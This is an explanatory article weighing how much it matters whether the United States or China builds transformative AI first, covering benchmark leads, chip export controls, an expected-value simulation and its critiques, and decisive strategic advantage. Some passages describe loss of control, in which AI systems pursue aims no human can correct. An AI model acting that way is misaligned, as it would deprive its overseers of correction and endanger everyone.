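# How much it matters which country develops transformative AI first

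## What does it mean for one country to develop transformative AI first?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The companies closest to building it are American and Chinese. Many people in government, industry and research think the long-run future would go better if one of these two countries built it before the other, and they usually prefer the United States. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, is typical in arguing that a good outcome "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first", and that democracies should be ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. How strong this preference should be depends on assumptions that its holders seldom spell out, including what they mean by "transformative AI" and by a country developing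 it "first".

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability. AGI is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at such work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI slightly less strictly, as AI that can automate most of the tasks that people do. An AGI that its maker never switched on would not be transformative, but a narrower system that automated chip design and AI research might be. Confusingly, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, now writes "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". When BIS (2026) announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" in November, it meant hardware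 already in data centres.

The leading country is the one whose developers, public or private, first have transformative AI. Its lead is how far ahead of the next country it is in AI capability, measured in time. Leads are hard to measure because developers release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely score exactly the same. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, describes three methods: compare the trailing country's model with the leading country's model that has the closest lower score, compare it with the one that has the closest higher score, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the time between them. Suppose American models score 50 in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in October. China is nine months behind if compared with the January model, three months behind if compared with the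 July model, and about six months behind if compared with a straight line between the two American scores. Analysts using the same data could therefore differ threefold in their estimates. The smooth line, which scaling01 favours, is the most sensible method.

### Which "first"?

It is not obvious that the contest to develop transformative AI has a finishing line. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a point after which one side has conclusively won. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, compares it to the development of the atomic bomb. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War.

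At least four events could count as being first. The simplest is a developer building the first model capable enough to transform the world. Public leaderboards are only a rough guide to when this happens, because companies hold models back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own.

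Developing AI first is different from using it widely. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says American investors are counting on frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) to raise productivity across the economy, while Beijing is pushing cheaper and more specialised AI into manufacturing and consumer services because it expects faster gains there. It is unclear which country uses AI more widely. In a July 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations reported using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. But Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used AI in November 2025, against 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans. China has a clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million at work in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States.

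A country with the world's second-best model could still be the first to deploy AI militarily if its army adopts new tools quickly. Anthropic expects a government that controls a model with a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, to deploy it within weeks. It also reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Arguments about lasting power usually rest on a fourth event, the start of self-accelerating research, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning of people who expect this: once human researchers no longer limit the pace, any gap between the leader and the rest keeps growing. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, models AI systems that enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold, and finds that shortages of computing power would limit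 the resulting speed-up to 25 times. If that pace lasted, six months would bring as much progress as twelve and a half years did before. Outsiders might not notice when self-accelerating research starts, because it would happen inside a company's own data centres.

### Companies build the systems

Companies, not governments, build frontier models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Speaking of "America's AI" or "China's AI" therefore assumes that a state can direct what those companies do with their models, or can at least inspect and block it. That may be true to different degrees in the two countries, and a crisis could quickly change how much control either state has.

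Anthropic describes Chinese labs as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Chinese Communist Party. Beijing may well be able to control them if it chooses, but the firms also have to please shareholders. In an assessment of Z.ai's model GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by mid-July. In the US, private decisions regularly shift the balance between the two countries. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has stopped selling them to China even though Washington allows it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story from November.

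State control also affects who comes first, because training a model depends on how much computing power ("compute") one project can gather, and a government could increase that amount by commandeering its companies' chips, without acquiring new ones. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, and it expects little change through 2027. The same forecasts put China only three to six months behind through 2028, because the American chips are divided among several companies. Google, the best supplied, has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, and OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent. In its scenario, Beijing pools two-thirds of China's share, or 10 per cent of the world total, in a single national project, while the leading American company works with 15 to 20 per cent.

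### The contest in late 2026

American models are ahead, but estimates of their lead differ. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, in data that run to the end of 2025. US government testers evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag may reach nine months.

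Other figures make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. But if a test has become easy for every leading model, a 3 per cent difference in scores may represent many months of work.

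Rankings can depend heavily on the choice of test. At the end of October, the firm Artificial Analysis revised its popular index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world to twelfth, and no Chinese model is in the new top ten. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports new scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for Kimi. He thinks the revision is reasonable because the older tests rewarded knowledge more than long, difficult work. CAISI and China Daily each belong to a government with an interest in the result, which is a reason to give more weight to Epoch AI and to tests that developers cannot prepare for. Among publicly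 available models, most of this evidence fits a Chinese lag of four to nine months.

Chips explain much of the lag. In May 2026, Anthropic cited an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cited a study projecting an elevenfold American advantage over China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. These figures look far worse for China than the 15 per cent share that AI Futures Project estimates, mainly because the Huawei figures cover only one company's production, while the 15 per cent covers all the computing power China has, including chips bought before the controls or smuggled in since. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, but AI Futures Project also concludes that compute is China's main constraint, and Anthropic quotes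 Chinese executives who complain of the same thing.

American policy on those chips loosened and then tightened within a year. Washington began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. Chinese firms had also been training models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the older rules did not cover. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute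 to companies headquartered in China, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. Smuggling remains a problem, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about it on 3 December.

Open-weight models complicate any ranking by country because a capability that a developer publishes soon spreads to other countries. Anyone with enough hardware can use the published numerical parameters to run and alter the model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. American companies use Chinese open-weight models too. Airbnb, for example, runs customer service on Alibaba's Qwen. In a later analysis, Epoch AI (2026) found that since January the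 best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's figure of eight months, and the two organisations use different sets of tests. The lag may also vary by skill. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, then due for open release, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. However, Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

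### The choice that governments face

Given this record, the choice is usually between a longer and a shorter American lead, rather than between the United States and China. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* framed it as a choice between the United States developing AGI 6 to 12 months before China and developing it 3 to 6 months before. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are similar. In the one it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the one it fears, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", though Anthropic's introduction to the paper also raises the possibility that China overtakes. On this reading, export controls can mostly just lengthen the lead of a country that would probably have been first anyway, and the extra months may matter much less than whether the United States or China wins.

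The starker comparison is still worth making, partly because it sets an upper limit on how much it matters which country is first, and partly because China might be first. The forecast in *Why America Wins* depends on AI research accelerating sharply in 2027 and 2028. The paper says that if this happens in the 2030s instead, China "will be in a strong position", with more home-made chips and a large advantage in electricity.

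### Three questions and two kinds of value

People who argue about the contest often slide between three questions:

1. Which country is likelier to be first?
2. How much better would the future be with one winner than with the other?
3. Should anyone race?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. AI Futures Project expects the United States to win and recommends strict enforcement of chip controls to anyone who cares about the contest, yet it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on an international framework. The LessWrong post says the idea of a national race is probably wrong-headed, but it accepts for the sake of argument that AGI will serve some great power's interests and asks why everyone assumes the American version would be better. Another LessWrong commenter splits the second question into whether a country's labs would produce a superintelligence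 that does what its makers intend and what the country's leaders would then do with it.

How much better one winner would be also depends on whose welfare counts. An American may prefer an American lead because it would make Americans richer and safer, and a Chinese citizen may prefer a Chinese lead for the same reason. Both can be right, but their reasons don't apply to a Brazilian. Impartial value counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever they live, and usually includes people not yet born. The LessWrong author, a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system, which is closer to the impartial question than most of the policy debate is. Anthropic's paper appeals in some places to the national security of the United States and other democracies and in others to risks to humanity, though an argument that succeeds on national interest may fail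 on impartial value.

### What the future might look like

Five long-run outcomes cover most of what people hope for or fear:

- Existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Much of the worry concerns loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that no human authority can correct.
- Lasting dictatorship is rule by one person, party or small group that nobody can remove, over one country or the whole world.
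- In domination by one accountable state, a single country has power over all others, but courts, elections or similar checks still bind its government.
- In a multipolar outcome, several states or groups keep comparable power after transformative AI arrives.
- A flourishing future is one in which people, and any other beings whose welfare matters, live very good lives for a very long time.

The last of these, a flourishing future, overlaps with others. Either an accountable dominant state or a multipolar world might lead to one, while lasting dictatorship makes it unlikely and catastrophe rules it out by definition. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the five outcomes as if they were mutually exclusive will count some futures twice.

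The outcomes people expect depend heavily on their prior beliefs about the technology. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in dominance expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals, so they think the winner determines whether the result is dictatorship or accountable rule. Believers in extinction expect humans to lose control no matter who builds it. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance between states, leaving a multipolar world in which countries compete mostly over wealth. National and impartial interests conflict most under the dominance view and least under the extinction view, where American and Chinese citizens would lose the same thing.

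## How can the difference between countries be calculated?

Anyone who prefers one country to be first holds, at least implicitly, two sets of beliefs: how likely each long-run outcome is under each leader, and how good each outcome would be. Expected value combines them. List the outcomes so that exactly one of them will happen, multiply each one's probability by its value, and add up the products:

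V(c) = Σ P(i | c leads) × v(i)

Here c is a country, i stands for each outcome in turn, and V(c) is the country's valuation. Flourishing overlaps with the other outcomes, so it is simplest to leave it off the list and raise their values to reflect the chance of it. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a very good future is worth 1.

| Outcome | Value | Probability if the US leads | Probability if China leads |
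|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0 | 10% | 15% |
| Lasting dictatorship | 0.4 | 15% | 35% |
| Domination by one accountable state | 0.9 | 25% | 5% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1.0 | 50% | 45% |
| **Valuation** | | **0.785** | **0.635** |

If catastrophe is worth 0, the sum collapses into a product of two numbers:

V(c) = S(c) × W(c)

S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and W is the average value of the futures without one. In the illustration, the American valuation, S × W, is 0.90 × 0.872 and the Chinese one is 0.85 × 0.747, a gap of 0.15. About 0.04 of the gap comes from survival (the difference in S times the average W) and about 0.11 from value (the difference in W times the average S).

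How the difference divides between the survival term and the value term depends partly on definitions. A dictatorship that wasted most of humanity's potential would count as an existential catastrophe, so one analyst might put it in the survival term, while another, who counts only extinction as a catastrophe, puts it in the value term. Their totals will be the same if they give the dictatorship the same probability and value. But they may argue about whether "safety" or "values" matters more when they only disagree about which term the dictatorship belongs in.

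### A simulation from 2024

The most complete public attempt to fill in the formula seems to be a Monte Carlo simulation that a pseudonymous blogger posted in 2024. It draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, repeats this 100,000 times, and averages the results. The blogger wanted to compare two American policies, racing China to transformative AI and leaving its development to China, and expected racing to come out worse.

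Extinction is worth 0 on the blogger's scale. A world in which an exclusive international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure is worth 1 on average, though the blogger did not claim that such a world would be the best possible, or even acceptable. All the inputs are personal guesses:

| Scenario | Mean risk of catastrophe | Mean value if avoided | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
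| The US is first in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China is first in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China is first and the US does not race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| A consortium is first | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The blogger gave China the higher risk mainly because they thought the problem of controlling advanced AI was getting less attention there, but went no higher than 20 per cent, believing that success depends more on how hard the problem is than on effort. The value of 0.80, which may look generous, reflects a low opinion of all governments' ability to handle the distant future and a 35 per cent chance that the Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the public and take power for themselves.

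In the first two rows, an American win is worth 0.855 and a Chinese win 0.640. The gap of 0.215 measures how much it matters which of them wins. About 0.09 of the gap comes from the survival term (a 10-point difference in risk times an average value of 0.875) and about 0.13 from the value term (a difference of 0.15 in value times an average survival chance of 0.85). Replacing a Chinese winner with an American one would be worth as much as removing a 21.5 per cent chance of extinction from a world that would otherwise be worth 1. More than half of this large difference depends on the guess that a surviving American-led world would be worth 0.95 and a Chinese-led one 0.80.

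The choice between racing and not racing is much closer. In the simulation, racing had a value of 0.754 and ceding had a value of 0.722. The value of racing ranges from 0.640 if the United States always loses to 0.855 if it always wins, so a value of 0.754 means that it won only about 53 per cent of the simulated races, a figure the blogger did not report. With these inputs, racing is better than ceding as long as the American chance of winning is above 38 per cent.

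On the same figures, racing hardly changes the average risk of catastrophe. The risk is 14.7 per cent in a race, if the United States wins 53 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent if it stays out. The model assumes that racing makes China more dangerous, but racing also gives the United States, which is assumed to be safer, a chance to win, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Anyone who thinks that a race makes AI development substantially more dangerous overall therefore disagrees with the model's assumptions.

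The blogger then tested a third policy, in which the United States refuses to race and campaigns for the consortium. If the campaign fails, China builds transformative AI alone. A 10 per cent chance of success gave an average of 0.748, slightly below the average for racing, and a 20 per cent chance gave 0.774, slightly above it. In the summary, the blogger therefore recommended the campaign if its chance of success was at least 20 per cent, but the two policies break even between 12 and 13 per cent. The difference matters because the blogger's fictional sceptic finds 10 per cent believable and 20 per cent too high.

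### How the lead changes the answer

The blogger meant to give the United States a one-year head start, and a win rate of 53 per cent is low for a lead of that size. The cause is a flaw in the simulation, which draws the two countries' dates independently. For each country, the blogger put 70 per cent of the probability on a date around 2035 and 30 per cent on a date around 2060, with wide margins. One draw might have the United States succeeding in 2033 and China in 2070, and the next might have the reverse. But most of this uncertainty is about how hard transformative AI is to build, which would be the same for both countries.

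The problem affects the outcome a lot, although the blogger, who noticed it, expected it to do so only "slightly". A commenter suggested drawing a single date for the United States and setting China's date one year later on average, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one year. The United States would then win 84 per cent of races. The race would be worth 0.821, so the advantage of racing over ceding would rise from 0.03 to 0.10, and the campaign for a consortium would need a 38 per cent chance of success to break even.

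The commenter's method can estimate the value of a longer lead, which is closer to the choice that governments face. A four-month lead, at the low end of the range for public models, gives the United States a 63 per cent chance of being first, and a nine-month lead, at the high end, gives it 77 per cent. Those five extra months add about 0.03 on the blogger's scale. A policy that extended the lead by that much would do more harm than good if it also raised the risk of catastrophe by more than about 3.4 percentage points. Going from 12 months to 24 also adds only about 0.03, because the United States is already likely to be first with a 12-month lead. The standard deviation of one year is arbitrary, and a smaller one would make the first few months of lead more valuable.

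The lead might also grow. Another commenter pointed out that if transformative AI needs much more computing power than today's models, China's shortage of chips will delay it by more years. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, and rising. But a large lead also weakens the case for speed. A third commenter argued that if China is far behind, the United States can use some of its lead to work on safety and still be first. The blogger agreed that a wider gap and earlier dates could reverse the result.

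### Changing the risks

Several readers disputed the risk estimates. One argued that catastrophe was probably less likely if China won without a race than if the United States won a race, because racing is bad for safety and American leaders were not handling it well. Lowering the estimated risk if China wins without a race from 15 per cent to below about 11 per cent would be enough to make ceding to China better than racing.

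The blogger chose the published risks to represent a typical reader and did not personally believe them. In reply to the same critic, the blogger put the risk at about 60 per cent, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45 per cent without one. Applying those risks to whichever country wins, with the values unchanged, gives 0.352 for racing and 0.468 for ceding, which reverses the headline conclusion that racing is better. Ceding would score higher even if an American victory were certain, because racing would then score only 0.38 (40 per cent of 0.95).

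Another objection is to the blogger's assumption that China would always be first if the United States didn't race. American industry might still be ahead without racing, and China might also slow down if it felt less pressure. The critic proposed using separate probabilities for the United States being first if it races and if it doesn't. Even if an America that doesn't race is no safer than one that does, it would need to be first only about a quarter of the time for not racing to be as good as racing.

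The table compares these changes, each made on its own.

| Change to the published inputs | Race | No race | Advantage of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.722 | +0.03 |
| Both countries share one timeline, with China a year behind | 0.821 | 0.722 | +0.10 |
| Risk from an unhurried China is 10% | 0.754 | 0.765 | −0.01 |
| The US is still first half the time without racing | 0.754 | 0.788 | −0.03 |
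| The blogger's own risks: 60% with a race, 45% without | 0.352 | 0.468 | −0.12 |

Only the second row favours racing more strongly than the original does. The corrections also interact. With a shared timeline and a one-year lead, an unhurried America would have to be first about three-quarters of the time to match the result of racing. The simulation therefore doesn't seem to settle whether to race. Its estimate of how much better an American win would be is a separate result, and not all of the last three changes affect it. For instance, slowing China down without a race doesn't affect how an American win in a race would compare with a Chinese one.

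Higher risks also change which term matters more. If the published risks doubled, to 20 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China, the gap between the countries would grow from 0.215 to 0.28, and the survival term would account for more than 60 per cent of it. The gap disappears for a pessimist one reader described, who values AI futures the same as extinction whichever country leads, but gives a small value to the consortium and a larger one to stopping altogether. Another reader said this was essentially their own view.

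### Good futures, bad futures and the shape of the uncertainty

The blogger drew the value of each future from a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), but was unsure whether this was the right shape. The curve for a Chinese win is twice as wide as the one for an American win, to reflect greater uncertainty. As a result, about 5 per cent of the Chinese-led worlds that avoid catastrophe are worse than extinction, against almost none of the American-led ones. The wider curve also makes the Chinese-led worlds about six times as likely to be at least 50 per cent better than the consortium (8 per cent against 1.4 per cent). This is less plausible, because few people who worry about authoritarian rule would say it is unusually likely to produce a utopia.

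A differently shaped distribution would not change the result if each future kept the same average value. But people who guess a typical value are often thinking of a median, which differs from the average in a skewed distribution. The blogger's fictional sceptic prefers a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and never falls below zero. Suppose that 0.95 and 0.80 are medians, and that about two-thirds of the draws fall within a factor of 1.3 of the median for the United States and 1.65 for China. The gap between the countries shrinks from 0.215 to about 0.16. If the factor for China is 2.2, the gap disappears, because with the medians fixed, more uncertainty raises the average. This is an odd reason to be indifferent between the two countries, and it suggests that anyone using such a model should think about the best and worst futures separately instead of choosing a convenient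 curve.

The worst futures need particular care because the scale has no lower limit, and a world of permanent mass suffering could be many times worse than extinction. Suppose that 5 per cent of the Chinese-led worlds that avoid catastrophe were worth −10. The Chinese valuation would fall from 0.640 to 0.208, and the gap would triple. If the same were true of the American-led worlds, both valuations would fall and the gap would shrink to 0.154. The comparison therefore depends on how much more likely a terrible dictatorship is under one country's leadership than under the other's, not just on whether it is possible under one of them.

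There is very little evidence for such a number. In the comments on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, one researcher reported a survey in which 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, against 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. The researcher said that online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, and another commenter suspected that the Chinese answers were noisier. Even accurate figures would describe the public rather than the people who would control the AI.

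If a country's average future were worse than extinction, the survival term would change sign, so a greater chance of survival would make it worse for that country to lead. The blogger was "anxiously uncertain" whether the futures in question are better than extinction.

The essay gives no numbers, but its claim about the best futures would matter far more than anything in the simulation. Its author tentatively expects people under an AI-equipped CCP to live fairly well, but thinks a pluralist society is much more likely to make the moral progress that the very best futures require. The difference between a good future and an excellent one "could be astronomical". Cutting the value of a Chinese-led future in the formula from 0.80 to an invented 0.10 raises the gap from 0.215 to 0.775. The difference in value would then account for more than nine-tenths of the gap, and the difference in catastrophe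 risk would hardly matter.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, by contrast, suggests that the CCP's determination to keep power may make it quicker to stop a dangerous AI, though its author would probably still prefer the United States to control an obedient one. The survival term would then favour China and the value term would favour the United States. Whether the survival term can outweigh the value term depends on the overall level of risk. With the blogger's values, no safety advantage could put China ahead if the American risk is 10 per cent, because a Chinese-led future with no risk would be worth 0.80 and an American-led one 0.855. If the American risk is 40 per cent, the two are equal when the Chinese risk is 29 per cent. An argument for preferring China on safety grounds therefore needs a high estimate of the danger as well as evidence that China would be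 safer.

### What the simulation leaves out

Some readers thought the comparison was misconceived, because few supporters of a pause want the United States to stop while China carries on. One, an advocate of an international project, said that a country can campaign for an agreement and keep competing until its rival signs. This does improve the result. If the fallback is a race worth 0.754 rather than a surrender worth 0.722, any chance of a consortium raises the average, provided that campaigning does no harm and does not slow the country down. The break-even probability of a consortium therefore falls from one in eight to zero. The blogger replied that the analysis was aimed at people who favour stopping alone, and sketched a version in which the United States tries to negotiate first.

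Lawfare likewise argues that two evenly matched competitors should consider cancelling the race. It also considers risk aversion, which a comparison of averages ignores. In the blogger's results, risk aversion slightly favours racing, because the variance is 0.123 with a race and 0.161 without one. This difference comes largely from the wide curve for Chinese-led futures.

The most serious omission may be strategic interaction, meaning that each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A commenter compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from mutual restraint but each has a reason to defect. The blogger conceded the point but did not know how to model it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a series of moves by the United States and China, but such a model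 still requires estimates of how good each outcome would be.

The calculation also leaves out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could trigger a war, for example by making each side fear that the other is about to overtake it, and that a loss of control would endanger everyone regardless of who was ahead. A nuclear war before anyone had transformative AI would not be part of the value assigned to either country developing it first, so the calculation would have to count it as a harm of the race itself.

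The headline figures also don't account for delay. The blogger supposed that China would take four years longer without a race and that a consortium would take about twenty years longer than a racing United States. Whether waiting is good depends on how life before transformative AI compares with life after it. A twenty-year delay could matter a great deal to people alive today, many of whom might die during it, but it would have little effect on a calculation dominated by the distant future.

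One commenter called the model false precision and doubted that, with so many guesses, it was any better than a simple ranking of outcomes. The blogger answered that a ranking can't identify the best policy, because that choice depends on how likely the outcomes are as well as how good they are. This seems right, since someone who ranks the consortium above an American win and an American win above a Chinese one still can't tell whether a one-in-ten chance of the consortium is worth pursuing. But a number such as 0.754 is useful mainly for finding out which guesses, if changed, would reverse the conclusion.

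### Other estimates

Few other numerical estimates exist. One of the blogger's critics had independently built a similar model and found that racing was bad. The critic had to "contort" the inputs to reverse that result, but called the model a rough draft. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asked in April 2025 whether anyone had written down a justification for preferring American AGI. No published expert survey seems to ask for the probability of catastrophe, or the value of the future, separately for an American and a Chinese lead.

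Prediction platforms host related forecasts, but not one on how much it matters which country develops transformative AI first. *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*, on the forecast-pooling website Metaculus, includes two forecasts conditional on whether China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026, but they concern the date of an early form of general AI, not what happens afterwards. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 2 per cent chance, from 26 forecasters, that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, whichever country built it. It also gave a 26 per cent chance of an American and Chinese treaty to control or monitor AI development by 2030, rising to 40 per cent by 2035. Both treaty figures are well above the one-in-eight chance that the consortium needed, but they came from only two forecasters, and a treaty that merely monitored development would fall far short of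 an exclusive joint project.

Surveys of overall risk at least show how large the survival term could be. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them already thought the danger was serious, and the question covers more outcomes and a longer period than the one on Metaculus. Suppose, following the blogger, that the risk is twice as high under a Chinese lead as under an American one. If the two risks average 2 per cent, the survival term is about 0.01 and hardly matters. If they average 25 per cent, it is about 0.15, which is larger than the value term. People who agree about the relative competence of the two countries can therefore disagree tenfold about how much it matters which is more competent.

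Better forecasts would need to distinguish the risk *given* that China leads from the risk *caused* by China leading. Since the United States is ahead now, a world in which China is first is probably one in which the contest was close or transformative AI arrived late. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both sides racing recklessly, while an American one might be long enough to allow more work on safety. It also suggests that a leading China would probably have brought its developers under central control, which could reduce racing inside the country. A forecaster estimating the risk in worlds where China leads should include all of these differences. But a government deciding whether to lengthen the American lead needs to know what would change if the leader were different and the date and margin were the same.

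In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method that could help. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views on AI risk, then measured how informative each answer would be about the chance that AI causes human extinction. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how much an expert's estimate would change if they learned which country developed transformative AI first, then repeat this with the date of development and the length of the lead held fixed.

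## Would being first give a country lasting power?

Calculations like these assume that the leading country will keep shaping the future long after it develops transformative AI. If its lead soon fades, the character of its government matters much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lasting American dominance is worth 0.9, lasting Chinese dominance is worth 0.5, and a world where the lead fades is worth 0.8 whichever country was ahead. If a lead has a 50 per cent chance of turning into lasting dominance, an American lead is worth 0.20 more than a Chinese one. If the chance is 5 per cent, the difference is 0.02. The survival term depends less on how long the lead lasts, because an AI that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe even if its makers were only a month ahead.

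*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". This standard is so high that the United States doesn't meet it today even against North Korea, which has a tiny economy but also nuclear weapons. A country could have great influence for a long time without meeting it, so being first is at least as likely to have lasting effects as it is to give a country a decisive strategic advantage.

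### Self-accelerating research

If AI speeds up AI research, the same lag in months becomes a wider gap in ability. At the 25-fold speed-up modeled by the AI Futures Project, China's present lag of roughly four to nine months would equal 8 to 19 years of research at the old pace.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if AI research accelerates rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above it. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31.

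The Gulf War comparison is better evidence that a lead of years would be decisive than that a lead of months would be. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a country would need to be two or three years ahead to open up a gap like the one in the Gulf War, and a lead of four to nine months would equal only three to eight years of normal progress. His claim that months could be decisive therefore rests on the much more speculative possibility that the first superintelligent systems could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, before anyone had time to build a new generation of weapons.

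Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. A country with AI at level 30, say, could perhaps dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level that dominates every level below it, even the one just before. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, likewise argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's, even if the United States reaches superintelligence a week earlier.

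This seems the right way to think about the problem, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because a sharp enough acceleration could put many levels between countries that are only months apart. The disagreement is about how sharp the acceleration would be and how long it would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up. They accept that improvements in algorithms might escape this limit, if each system finds the efficiency gains that make the next one possible.

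They also argue that even if research does accelerate sharply, a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if someone in it still controls the AI, and very fast development makes it more likely that nobody does. People should therefore assign less probability to one country dominating and more to existential catastrophe.

Gradual AI progress would not necessarily prevent one country from dominating either. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputed the common view that if AI developed like a faster Industrial Revolution, trade, theft and coalitions would always keep rivals close behind. He later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and offered an improved version.

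### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Even a large lead in AI might not let a country dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. Deterrence rests on a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani described in an interview with 80,000 Hours as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. To remove that ability, the leading country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons at once or intercept nearly all of those that survived.

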